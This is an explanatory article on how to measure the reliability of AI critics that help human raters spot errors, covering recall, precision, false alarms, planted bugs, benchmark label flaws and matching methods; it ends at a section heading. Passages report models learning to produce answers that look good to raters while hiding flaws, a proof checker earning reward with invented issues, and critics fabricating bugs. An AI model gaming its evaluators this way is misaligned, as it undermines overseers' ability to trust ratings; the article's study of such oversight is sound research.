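# Measuring how reliable an AI critic is as an aid to human raters

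## What does a critic do for a human rater, and what counts as reliable?

An AI critic is a language model that reads a question and its answer and writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. Developers show these comments to raters, the people who judge AI answers, so that the raters notice errors they would otherwise miss. But critics can also overlook errors or report errors that don't exist. Researchers therefore test critics on answers with known errors, and separately check whether raters reach the right verdict more often with a critic's help.

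Raters' verdicts matter because developers use them to train models and to evaluate finished ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's judgements of answers, trains a second model to predict those judgements, and then trains the answering model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In both training and evaluation, an error that raters overlook is treated as good work. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, warn that a model trained on such ratings may learn to give answers that look good to the rater but have systematic flaws. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, still trace the oversight of AI systems back to human judgement, and they note that each generation of models gives people longer and more complex outputs to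 judge.

Raters miss a lot. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to check the factual accuracy of sentences from responses by Google's Gemini model, and individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had marked "flawless". When the critic alleged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the reviewer found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which the critic alleged a problem.

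Saunders and colleagues explicitly assume that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer unaided, and the case for a critic depends on this assumption. For example, checking that a bug is real usually takes less work than finding it.

### One critique in full

McAleese and colleagues called their critic CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they trained to write critiques. One of their samples uses a programming task from Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*. The task is to write a Python function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". GPT-4's answer turns both locations into absolute paths and then compares the two as text:

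```
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
    raise FileAccessError(...)
```

CriticGPT flagged a `startswith` check as insecure because a user could bypass it with symbolic links or a similarly named directory. It recommended the function `os.path.commonpath` or a more robust method. The criticism is correct, since the path "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" begins with "/safedir" and lies outside that directory, yet the function opens it. A symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another place on the disk, can also sit inside "/safedir" and lead out of it. Well before CriticGPT existed, Perry and colleagues counted a solution to this task as secure only if it blocked both symbolic links and "..", the notation for a parent directory. They also saw AI assistants make this mistake often. However, the recommended `commonpath` fixes only part of the problem because it also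 compares paths as text. Applied to these two absolute paths, it would stop the similarly named directory but let the symbolic link through.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement for general readers, prints only this complaint, while the paper's appendix has the whole critique. CriticGPT next faulted the code for opening the file in read mode because some users might need to write to it, but the task does not require writing. It then warned against opening files "without a specific mode", although the code specifies one. It also objected to printing error messages and to catching every kind of exception. Both objections are defensible as general advice but minor in a function this small. McAleese and colleagues remark that the critic overstates the severity of everything after the security flaw.

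Whether a critique is good depends on which properties one counts. McAleese and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim, while the other raises two minor quibbles and contains no falsehood. They therefore had people score several properties separately, including whether the critique caught a particular bug and whether it contained an invented one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), a collection of graded critiques of philosophical positions, makes a similar distinction. Under its grading rules, adding a significantly wrong claim to a good critique typically lowers its correctness rating without changing its strength rating.

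CriticGPT is no longer current. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that it suited simpler tasks and was not fit for deployment. The OpenAI code reviewer they describe can search a whole code base and run programs. But newer tools still produce a mix of valid and invalid comments. For *CodeReviewBench* (2026), human judges examined 150 comments from 11 automated code reviewers and found that 91 comments (61%) identified a real issue.

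### Four outcomes and two ways of counting

Suppose evaluators give a critic 100 answers. They know that 40 contain one error each, and they have established that the other 60 are clean, meaning free of any error that matters. For each answer, the critic either flags a problem or flags nothing, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts here are invented.

| | Critic flags the answer | Critic stays silent | Total |
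|---|---|---|---|
| Answer has a known error | 30 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 40 |
| Clean answer | 15 (false alarms) | 45 (correct silences) | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Recall is the share of known errors that the critic finds, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, 30 of 45, or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean answers that it flags, 15 of 60, or 25%.

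Precision depends on the share of answers that contain errors as well as on the critic. If only 4 answers in every 100 contained an error, the same critic would on average raise 3 correct flags and 24 false ones, and its precision would fall from 67% to 11% even though its behaviour had not changed. A test set full of errors therefore overstates the precision of a critic that will later work on mostly sound answers. Recall and the false-alarm rate do not change with the share of errors, provided the errors are equally hard to find.

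Some critics have to write a critique even when the answer is perfect. Saunders and colleagues set up their model this way, and they use a separate score, the probability the model assigns to the answer having a flaw, to decide whether to ask for a critique. Without that filter, the model would flag all 100 answers, so its recall and false-alarm rate would both be 100%.

Papers on this subject use "false positive" in opposite senses. In *ScalePRM* (2025) it means a sound step in a mathematical solution that the checking model marks as wrong, which is a false alarm. In *SLMJury* (2026) it means a wrong solution that the judging model accepts, which is a miss. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also treats agreement with the answer as the positive result, so a fabricated objection to a right answer counts as a false negative.

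The table counts whole answers. Evaluators can instead count individual complaints, which may give quite different results for the same critic. If the critic wrote 80 complaints about the 45 answers it flagged, and 24 of them each correctly describe a different known error, its precision per complaint is 24 of 80, or 30%. Its recall is 24 of 40, or 60%, compared with 75% when counting answers. Recall is lower because the critic flagged six of the flawed answers only for false reasons.

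A false-alarm rate per complaint is harder to define, because nobody can list all the complaints a critic could have made about a clean answer but didn't. It can be defined when the answer comes in fixed units, such as the steps of a proof. Some complaints are also hard to classify as simply true or false. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of automated code review, sorts complaints into confirmed, which match an issue a human reviewer raised; plausible, which are factually correct but match no human comment; and fabricated. Under this scheme, the complaint about `startswith` would count as confirmed if a reviewer had raised the flaw, the one about error messages would probably count as plausible, and the one about a missing file mode is fabricated.

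### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A critic scored only on whether its verdicts are right gets credit for calling a wrong answer wrong, even if its reason is false. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem while training a model to check mathematical proofs. The model listed the issues it found and scored the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. The training reward for the content of its output was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the model's score and s the expert's, so the model could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the issues.

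Shao and colleagues then trained a second model to check whether the listed issues exist and whether they justify the score, and they added its grade to the reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second model produced these quality figures and also supplied the training signal, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, a test of score accuracy alone could not have detected any gain. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) therefore checks both the verdict on a proof and whether the issue raised matches the one an expert marked.

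A critic's false reasons do particular damage when the reader is a person. Raters may never notice that a reason is bad if they don't check it. If they do check and find nothing wrong, they may conclude that the answer is sound and miss a real error elsewhere. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people read a model's moral reasoning, trust was more closely tied to agreeing with the verdict than to detecting errors in the reasoning.

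### Confidence

If a critic gives a confidence level with each complaint, raters can use those levels to decide which complaints to check. The critic is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its complaints are right. For example, about 80% of the complaints it gives 80% confidence should be right. If only half of them are, the critic is overconfident.

To be useful to a rater, a critic's confidence has to be well calibrated and also higher for right complaints than for wrong ones. The invented critic above was right in 30% of its complaints. If it attached a confidence of 30% to every complaint, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the rater tell the 24 right complaints from the 56 wrong ones.

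It also matters what a critic's confidence refers to. Saunders and colleagues distinguish the probability that an answer contains some flaw from the probability that a particular critique is valid and helpful. For example, when a proof reaches an impossible result but the faulty step is hard to find, a critic can have good grounds for saying the proof is flawed but poor grounds for saying which step is wrong.

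### From a correct critic to a better verdict

All these measures concern whether the critic is right. To find out whether raters judge better with it, evaluators measure assisted accuracy, which is how often raters reach the known right verdict when they see the critic's output. A critic with high recall adds nothing if it finds only the errors that raters would have found anyway. It can also do harm through over-reliance, when raters follow its mistakes and do worse than they would alone. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing bugs the critic had invented. Overall accuracy can hide such harm. Shi and colleagues found that raters with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors even where their total accuracy went up. However, the comparison was observational, and the assistants proposed answers or filled in parts of the task rather than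 writing critiques.

Misleading answers put both results in doubt. These are wrong answers that somebody wrote, selected or trained to look right to whoever checks them, so their errors may lie where neither raters nor critics tend to look. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people wrote summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Raters found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with eight model-written critiques, a large improvement that still left more than half of the flaws unfound. A misleading answer may also mislead the critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 85–100% of the reviews in which a critic endorsed a wrong answer had adopted that answer's framing without checking it. A rater who relies on such a review sees the answer's mistake repeated and endorsed.

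A model that gives the verdict itself needs fewer tests, because one can compare its verdict with the right answer. A critic produces text that a person has to read, check and act on. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as the probability that it is correct times the savings if it is, minus the effort of checking it, minus the probability that it is incorrect times the damage from a false alarm. Suppose catching a real bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is then worth showing if the probability that it is correct exceeds 15/70, or about 21%. If checking takes 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 30/70, or about 43%. A critic with a precision of 30% would therefore help raters who need 5 minutes to check a comment, but waste the time of those who need 20.

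For this reason, Trębacz and colleagues treat the automatic checks that score a model's code during training and the reviewer that advises programmers as separate designs. The automatic checks are allowed to be over-sensitive, because catching errors matters more there than avoiding false alarms. The reviewer trades some recall for precision, since people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. Predictability also matters. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a person who either accepts an AI recommendation or solves the task alone, and in its experiments the most accurate AI did not always produce the best team.

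The same model affects raters differently depending on which parts of its output they see. The fact-checking model that Jain and colleagues built was right 87.7% of the time by itself, much more often than the individual raters. Raters who saw its explanations, labels and confidence relied on it too much, while those who saw only the search results and evidence it had gathered trusted it more appropriately.

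## Where do the known errors and right answers come from?

Evaluators need to know which errors the answers contain to compute a critic's recall, and which answers contain no errors to compute its false-alarm rate. Researchers call this knowledge ground truth. To get it, they can plant errors, collect errors that someone has already caught, run tests, wait for events to show which answer was right, write a program that checks answers, ask experts, or use a stronger model's judgments. The method determines which kinds of error the critic is tested on and how often the labels are wrong.

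### Planted errors

Someone who puts an error into an answer knows exactly where it is. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs in code, a procedure they call tampering, to obtain most of CriticGPT's training data and one of their two test sets. They started from real ChatGPT tasks in which Python made up at least half the lines of the response, and they kept only the largest block of code as the answer. Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT did the planting. For each answer, a contractor worked through four steps:

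1. Edit the code so that it contains a subtle bug.
2. Describe the bug in writing, as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. Run an AI critic on the edited code and check that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic finds the bug too easily, plant a trickier one.
4. Rate four critiques of the edited code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description.

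In the paper's example, a function should return n separate empty lists. The original code, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, does so. The contractor changes it to `[[]] * n`, which repeats a single list n times, so an item added to one list appears in all of them. The bug is easy to overlook because both versions print the same output until someone changes a list.

OpenAI did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule. Even so, McAleese and colleagues report that working against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the research team and AI critics. Contractors produced much of the data while working against ChatGPT, and much of it while working against an early CriticGPT. This filtering can bias a comparison between critics because it selects bugs that are hard for one particular model.

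McAleese and colleagues give several reasons for planting bugs instead of collecting critiques of unaltered answers. Style influences people's preferences between critiques, so a critic may look better than it is. Contractors may also be unable to check an obscure complaint, or may miss an important bug that no critique mentions. Many unaltered answers have no severe bug, so critiques of them are of little use for training a critic. Existing collections of bugs would avoid some of these problems, but their code would look less like code that language models write.

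The contractors' ratings support using a reference bug. Contractors agreed with each other much more on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive, petty or partly invented. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when the code had a planted bug than when the critiques were of ordinary low-rated answers with no bug on record. However, the contractors who planted the bugs rated their own descriptions higher than independent raters did, so for the evaluation OpenAI made sure nobody rated a critique they had written.

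Editing could also leave traces that a critic learns to recognise instead of the bug itself. McAleese and colleagues tested for this by training classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code. Small classifiers did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so they can't have relied only on the traces that the classifier used.

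The same approach works for prose. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, the people who wrote misleading summaries also recorded the flaw they had intended, usually one per summary.

Evaluators can use planted errors to measure a critic's recall, but planting errors doesn't give them answers known to be free of errors. The model-written code that a contractor edits may already contain bugs, so a critic's complaint about something other than the planted bug may still be right. For the same reason, someone has to check the unedited version before evaluators can use it to count false alarms.

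### Natural errors that someone has already caught

McAleese and colleagues' other test set consists of bugs that ChatGPT produced without being asked to. They took programming tasks where the original rater had scored the answer low and described a clear problem, and used that description as the reference.

The natural bugs were easier for people to critique than the planted ones, and less severe on average. When people wrote critiques without help, independent raters judged the critiques comprehensive more often on the natural bugs. These bugs were easier partly because each one entered the set only if a person had already found it. The set leaves out model-made bugs that people overlook, which are the ones a critic is most useful for. A critic's recall on the natural bugs is therefore probably higher than its recall on all the bugs that models make.

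For most of the project, the main score was the share of planted bugs that a critic caught. McAleese and colleagues later checked whether this score also predicted performance on natural bugs by comparing it with the share of each model's critiques on the natural set that were comprehensive. The two scores measure different things, so we can compare how models rank on the two sets but not subtract one score from the other.

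They found that the advantage only partly carried over. Relative to ChatGPT, the version of CriticGPT that relied on reinforcement learning alone did better on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On the natural set, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues attributed this to the critic's greater caution and to training it with less computing power.

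Two further comparisons show that training on planted bugs did help with natural ones. This critic had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar budget. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse on both the planted and natural sets, although GPT-4 graded that comparison instead of people. A search step that makes the critic write more complaints and then selects the best-scoring critique also generally improved results on both sets.

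A developer who tracks only the score on planted bugs can therefore see it rise while the critic stops mentioning other kinds of error. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the errors, since their errors might resemble a model's own mistakes more closely than those planted by contractors do. Both of the sets in the study consist mostly of short pieces of code. The researchers did not study bugs spread over many lines, which are harder to describe as a single known error.

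### Answers settled by tests or by later events

Software tests can reveal errors that no person has noticed. In a separate experiment, McAleese and colleagues used difficult competition problems that had a test suite, a set of checks that run a program and compare its behaviour with what the problem requires. They sampled ChatGPT's solutions to a problem until they had one that passed the tests and one that failed. They could then ask contractors which solution was correct and check their answers against the test results.

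Tests of a program's behavior supply a right verdict on whether it works, so evaluators can use them to measure how accurately raters judge programs with a critic's help. A failed test shows that the program misbehaves, but often not which line is at fault or why. An evaluator who wants to know whether a critic found the actual bug still has to locate that bug.

Known errors and right answers sometimes come from later events. When software maintainers fix a reported bug, their change shows where the problem was. Researchers can check a forecast once the outcome is known, although a badly reasoned forecast may still come true. Later events don't help with questions that nobody ever resolves.

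SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of programming ability, combines the two methods. Its problems come from issues that maintainers of 12 open-source Python projects have resolved. Each problem has tests that fail on the old code but should pass once a model fixes the issue, and other tests that check that the change hasn't broken anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of these problems, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

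Many flaws remained after this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team checked the flaws they reported. At least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description, and 5.1% had other flaws.

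In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about the expected kinds of data. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentions that name. A programmer can fix the tool without creating a function of that name, but the fix will then fail the tests.

The audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. But it found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of all 500 are flawed.

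If evaluators used such tests to label the answers a critic reviews, they would record some correct answers as wrong. A critic that rightly raised no objection would then count as having missed an error, and one that invented an objection might get credit for finding an error.

Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken in SWE-bench Pro, a newer set that the company had recommended as a replacement. Some tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. This was the problem human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents, with a human making the final judgement, found it in 4.1%. A critic that pointed out what such a fix leaves undone would be right, but evaluators would record a false alarm because the fix passed the tests.

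Another problem with public records is that a model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. A critic that had memorised a known bug could flag it without being able to find new ones, so its measured recall would be too high.

### Tasks with a programmed checker

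For a few tasks, a program can judge criticisms as well as answers. Saunders and colleagues wrote checkers for four of them:

| Task | What the answering model does | What a valid critique names | Example of a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Adds two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | In 505579 + 900050 = 1505629, the sixth digit from the right should be 4 |
| 3-SAT | Sets variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds | A clause that does not hold | "Not g, or f, or a" fails, because g is true while f and a are false |
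| Alphabetizing | Puts a list of words in order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order | "Evolve" comes after "estimate" in the alphabet |
| RACE | Answers several multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right option | The answer to question 2 should be A |

Saunders and colleagues picked tasks in which a critique is easier to judge than the answer itself. For example, checking a complaint about a 3-SAT clause requires looking up only three values, while confirming that the whole answer is right requires checking every clause. They also adjusted the difficulty, for instance by changing the number of digits, so that the tasks were hard but possible for most models.

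The wrong answers are natural errors because the models produce them. The checker can also identify clean answers and test whether each complaint is true. It can list every valid complaint a critic could make, which nobody can do for an essay. Evaluators can therefore measure recall, precision and false alarms on as many examples as they like. RACE is a partial exception because its questions come from an existing reading-comprehension dataset, and a checker for it has to rely on the dataset's answer key.

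But these errors are much simpler than those in ordinary answers. An addition has no misleading emphasis or important omission, and its wrong digits don't differ in severity as flaws in medical advice do. The results of Saunders and colleagues are another reason for caution. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, but the trend on the four checkable tasks was less clear, though broadly similar. The researchers saw no strong reason to regard that trend as fundamental.

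### Expert labels

Most answers that raters judge have no tests or programmed checker, so evaluators turn to experts. An expert can locate an error, explain why it matters and judge whether an unexpected complaint is fair. Experts can also check the answer keys and automatic graders that other evaluations depend on.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, organised such a check for six sets of physics questions. Faculty members and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, examined answers that the original evaluation had marked wrong, and the organisers matched each question to someone who knew the subfield. The experts attributed each case to a model error, where the answer is wrong; a grader error, where the answer is right but the grading program fails to recognise it; or a benchmark error, where the question or the reference solution is defective.

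Three of the six sets draw on publicly available exercises and examinations. In those three sets, the experts traced 148 of 152 cases to the grader or the benchmark and four to the model. In one case, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the reference solution was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the grading program gave the answer no credit because it compares how formulas are written.

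After the experts' corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 13.0% to 94.6% on the PRISM-Physics question set, and from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by specialists. Ansari and colleagues also dropped defective questions, so the scores before and after do not cover the same questions. On PRISM-Physics they kept 74 of 100 questions. Even if every originally accepted answer had been among those 74, the old score would have risen only to about 18%, so the change in grading must account for most of the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam they kept 116 of 202 questions, and dropping the rest could in principle explain the whole increase.

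These figures are a limited guide to label errors in general because of how the cases were selected. For four of the six sets, including the three drawn from public sources, the experts looked only at questions on which every GPT-5.6-Sol attempt had been marked wrong, so they could find right answers that the grader had rejected but not wrong answers that it had accepted. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same gap, since it covered only problems that a model often failed. This gap matters in a test of critics because an undetected wrong answer among the supposedly clean ones raises the false-alarm rate.

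### How 5% wrong labels distort a false-alarm rate

Suppose evaluators have 1,000 answers that they believe are clean, but 5% of the labels are wrong, so 50 of the answers contain a real error. That share is realistic, since it is close to the 6% of "flawless" ChatGPT answers that second raters marked down in the study by McAleese and colleagues. The evaluators now test two invented critics on the 1,000 answers:

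| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| True false-alarm rate | 2% | 4% |
| Flags on the 950 clean answers | 19 | 38 |
| Flags on the 50 mislabelled answers | 40 | 10 |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 59 of 1,000 = 5.9% | 48 of 1,000 = 4.8% |

Critic A raises half as many false alarms as critic B, but its measured false-alarm rate is higher because more than two thirds of its supposed false alarms are real errors that the labellers overlooked.

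The measured false-alarm rate is (1 − e) × f + e × r, where e is the share of supposedly clean answers that contain an error, f is the true false-alarm rate, and r is the critic's recall on those mislabelled answers. If e is 5%, a critic that never raises a false alarm but has a recall of 80% would get a measured rate of 4%. The distortion is smaller for a critic that raises many false alarms: with a true rate of 25% and a recall of 75%, the measured rate would be 27.5%.

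The table assumes that critics find the mislabelled errors as easily as other errors. The mislabelled errors are probably harder than average to find, since the labellers missed them, so the real distortion may be smaller.

Wrong labels among the known errors usually distort the results less. If 5% of the answers recorded as wrong were correct, critic A's measured recall would fall from 80% to about 76%.

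Evaluators can correct much of the error in the measured false-alarm rates without relabelling all 1,000 answers. If an expert rereads the 59 answers that critic A flagged and the 48 that critic B flagged, and corrects their labels, the measured rates become about 2.0% for A and 3.8% for B, which ranks the critics correctly. The expert should judge the answers independently of the critiques, because a persuasive but false critique could lead the expert to change a correct label to a wrong one.

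### A stronger model's verdict

Expert time is expensive, so some researchers use a more capable model instead. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, had eight models write mathematics questions, answer each other's questions and criticise the answers. They used the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which they describe as substantially stronger than all eight, as a proxy for the truth.

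By this standard, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet GPT-5.4 agreed with the verdict in 95.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's critiques. Across the eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while GPT-5.4's agreement with their critiques stayed between 88% and 96%. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them. If they are right, even a weak model could be a useful critic.

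The agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look. Marro and colleagues also report an F1 score for each model, which combines precision and recall and ignores cases in which both sides give the negative verdict. GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 score is 0.976. If there were no such cases, 95.3% agreement would give an F1 score of 2 × 0.953 / (1 + 0.953), which is also 0.976. Nearly all the verdicts therefore seem to have been the same. A critic that gave this verdict every time, without reading the answers, would have agreed with GPT-5.4 about as often. The scores of the other seven models follow nearly the same pattern.

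The meaning of the 95.3% then depends on which verdict was more common. If nearly all the critiques alleged an error, the figure is similar to precision and leaves out the errors that GPT-3.5 Turbo missed. If nearly all of them approved the answer, the figure barely measures the ability to find errors.

Mistakes that the critic and the stronger model share would distort the figure further. Suppose both judge 100 answers as right or wrong, and the stronger model misjudges 5 of them. A critic that misjudges the same 5 and 5 others is 90% accurate, but it agrees with the stronger model on 95 answers. A perfect critic would also agree on 95, so both critics would have the same agreement rate. If the first critic's 10 mistakes were all on answers that the stronger model judged correctly, it would agree with that model on only 85.

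Shared mistakes are plausible, since language models learn from overlapping material. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.4 also come from the same developer.

To find errors that critics had missed, Marro and colleagues compared unrefuted answers to the same question. If two such answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. They found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%). The rate was 14.5–18.3% for pairs involving GPT-3.5 Turbo and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models. This suggests that fewer wrong answers go unrefuted when the answering models are strong. But the method misses errors that both models make, and it also relies on GPT-5.4 to judge which pairs are contradictory.

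Human judges offer a more independent check. In the main experiment, they decided 61 claims on which the automated judges had disagreed, and they could consult language models. Mistakes that the automated judges share would mostly be among the claims on which they agreed. To find them, evaluators would have to give experts a random sample of those claims to judge without a model's help.

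## How is it measured whether a critic finds the real errors?

Once evaluators have a set of known errors, they can calculate a critic's recall:

recall = (known errors that the critic names) / (all known errors)

Each known error counts once, even if several of the critic's complaints mention it. Deciding which errors the critic has named is difficult because it writes free text, which rarely matches the wording in the record of known errors.

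Take the planted bug in which `[[]] * n` repeats one list n times instead of creating n separate lists. Here are four complaints, invented for illustration, that a critic could make about that code:

| Complaint | Points to the faulty line? | Names the bug? |
|---|---|---|
| All the entries are the same list, so a change to one appears in all of them | Yes | Yes |
| This line may behave unexpectedly later on | Yes | Unclear |
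| This line is slow when n is large | Yes | No |
| The function returns lists that are not independent (attached to the function's first line) | No | Yes |

Evaluators settle such cases mainly by asking a person, comparing locations in the text, or splitting critiques into single points and having a model match them.

### Asking a person

McAleese and colleagues call their measure "critique-bug inclusion". A rater sees the code, the description of the recorded bug and the critique, then answers the question "Did this critique point out the particular problem described just above?" on a scale from 1 ("definitely missed") through 4 ("I'm unsure") to 7 ("definitely included"). If the code contains several planted bugs, the rater scores the critique separately for each one.

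To turn these scores into recall, evaluators have to choose a cut-off. Suppose raters score a critic on 200 known bugs and give 130 of them a 6 or 7, another 20 a 5, and the rest a 4 or lower. Recall is 65% if only a 6 or 7 counts as finding the bug, and 75% if a 5 counts too.

The raters in this study saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. Ratings are more consistent within such a comparison than across different tasks, so McAleese and colleagues often report win rates, meaning how frequently one critic scores higher than another. Win rates don't measure recall, because a critique that scores 2 beats one that scores 1 even though both almost certainly missed the bug.

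The same form also has a question about comprehensiveness: "Are there any clear and severe problems that the critique missed?" Raters agreed less on this question and on those about nitpicks and invented problems than on whether the critique named the recorded bug, which McAleese and colleagues consider more objective. Checking for the recorded bug only requires comparing two descriptions, whereas judging comprehensiveness requires knowing every serious problem in the code.

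Critique-bug inclusion is therefore the safer measure for comparing two critics. A small difference in comprehensiveness may come from who did the rating, and evaluators need more ratings to rule that out. But critique-bug inclusion is also much narrower, since a critique can score 7 for naming the recorded bug while missing three worse ones.

### Comparing locations

Many critics attach each complaint to a quotation from the answer, so a program can check whether the quotation overlaps the error. But location alone is a poor test. In the table above, it would accept the complaint about speed and reject the correct complaint attached to the wrong line.

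In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant errors in scientific papers, then tested AI systems that review papers by writing a list of comments. They use a comment's location only as a filter. A comment passes if the altered text covers at least 75% of the passage the comment quotes, or if that passage covers at least 75% of the altered text. A model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the comment's explanation matches the recorded error, and a rating of 3 or more counts as a find.

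Nguyen and colleagues varied the 75% overlap threshold on 58 cases from mathematics papers. At 75%, 138 pairings of a comment with an error passed the filter, but the systems got credit for only 25 errors. At 50%, 377 pairings passed, but the number of credited errors rose by only two. Recall therefore depends much more on the judging model than on the exact threshold. That model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, also planted the errors and wrote the reference explanations, so it may favour comments that describe an error the way it would.

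### Splitting critiques into single points

A critique often makes several points at once, and a reference critique may do so too. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, introduced a method called MetaCritique that breaks both texts into "atomic information units", the smallest statements that make sense on their own. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review.
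2. GPT-4 splits the reference critique and the critic's critique into units.
3. For each unit of the reference critique, GPT-4 decides whether the critic's critique states or implies it.

Recall is the number of reference units that the critic covers, divided by the number of all reference units. Precision is the share of the critic's own units that are factually correct. The F1 score combines the two:

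F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Sun and colleagues tested the matching step on 100 questions with flawed answers. Two postgraduate students labelled the units, and a third reviewed their work. GPT-4 matched these labels for 85–87% of the units, and another person, who labelled a random sample of 100, matched them for 85–86%.

A matcher that is wrong about one time in seven still distorts recall considerably. If it judges a share a of the units correctly, whether or not the critic covered them, then

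measured recall = a × (true recall) + (1 − a) × (1 − true recall)

If the matcher is right 86% of the time about whether a critic found an error, a critic with a true recall of 90% would appear to have 79%, and one with 30% would appear to have 36%. The matcher's mistakes shrink the difference between the two critics from 60 percentage points to 43.

MetaCritique's recall also differs from recall over known errors. GPT-4 writes the reference critique, so a critic is not penalized for missing an error that GPT-4 also missed. The reference can contain suggestions as well as errors, and an error described in four units counts four times as much as one described in a single unit. Evaluators who have a list of known errors can avoid these problems by using it as the reference and counting errors instead of units. Sun and colleagues add that recall suits creative tasks poorly, because many different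 critiques of a story can be equally good and nobody can collect them all.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, use a similar comparison for training. Their model reads two answers, writes a critique and chooses the better answer. Another model extracts the core points from this critique and from one written by a person, leaves out nitpicks, and computes a similarity S based on F1. The critique earns a reward of its own only if S is above 0.5:

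R_process = 1 if S > 0.5, otherwise 0

The total reward R also depends on the choice:

- R = −1 if the output has the wrong format
- R = 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer
- R = 1 + λ × R_process if it chooses the right answer

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the critique matters. Suppose the person made four core points and the model makes six, three of which match. Under the usual definitions, recall is 75%, precision is 50% and F1 is 0.6, so the critique gets the extra reward. If the model makes ten points and the same three match, recall is still 75% but F1 falls to 0.43, so the critique does not get the extra reward.

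Wang and colleagues tested several scoring methods on 49 critiques they had hand-labelled as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini judged 24 of them correctly when asked only whether the critique was correct, and 42 when it compared the critique's core points with a human critique and used F1. With the same change, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 to 45. The sample is small, but differences this large suggest that a written reference helps a model judge critiques, much as a recorded bug helps human raters.

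### Recall depends on which errors are in the test

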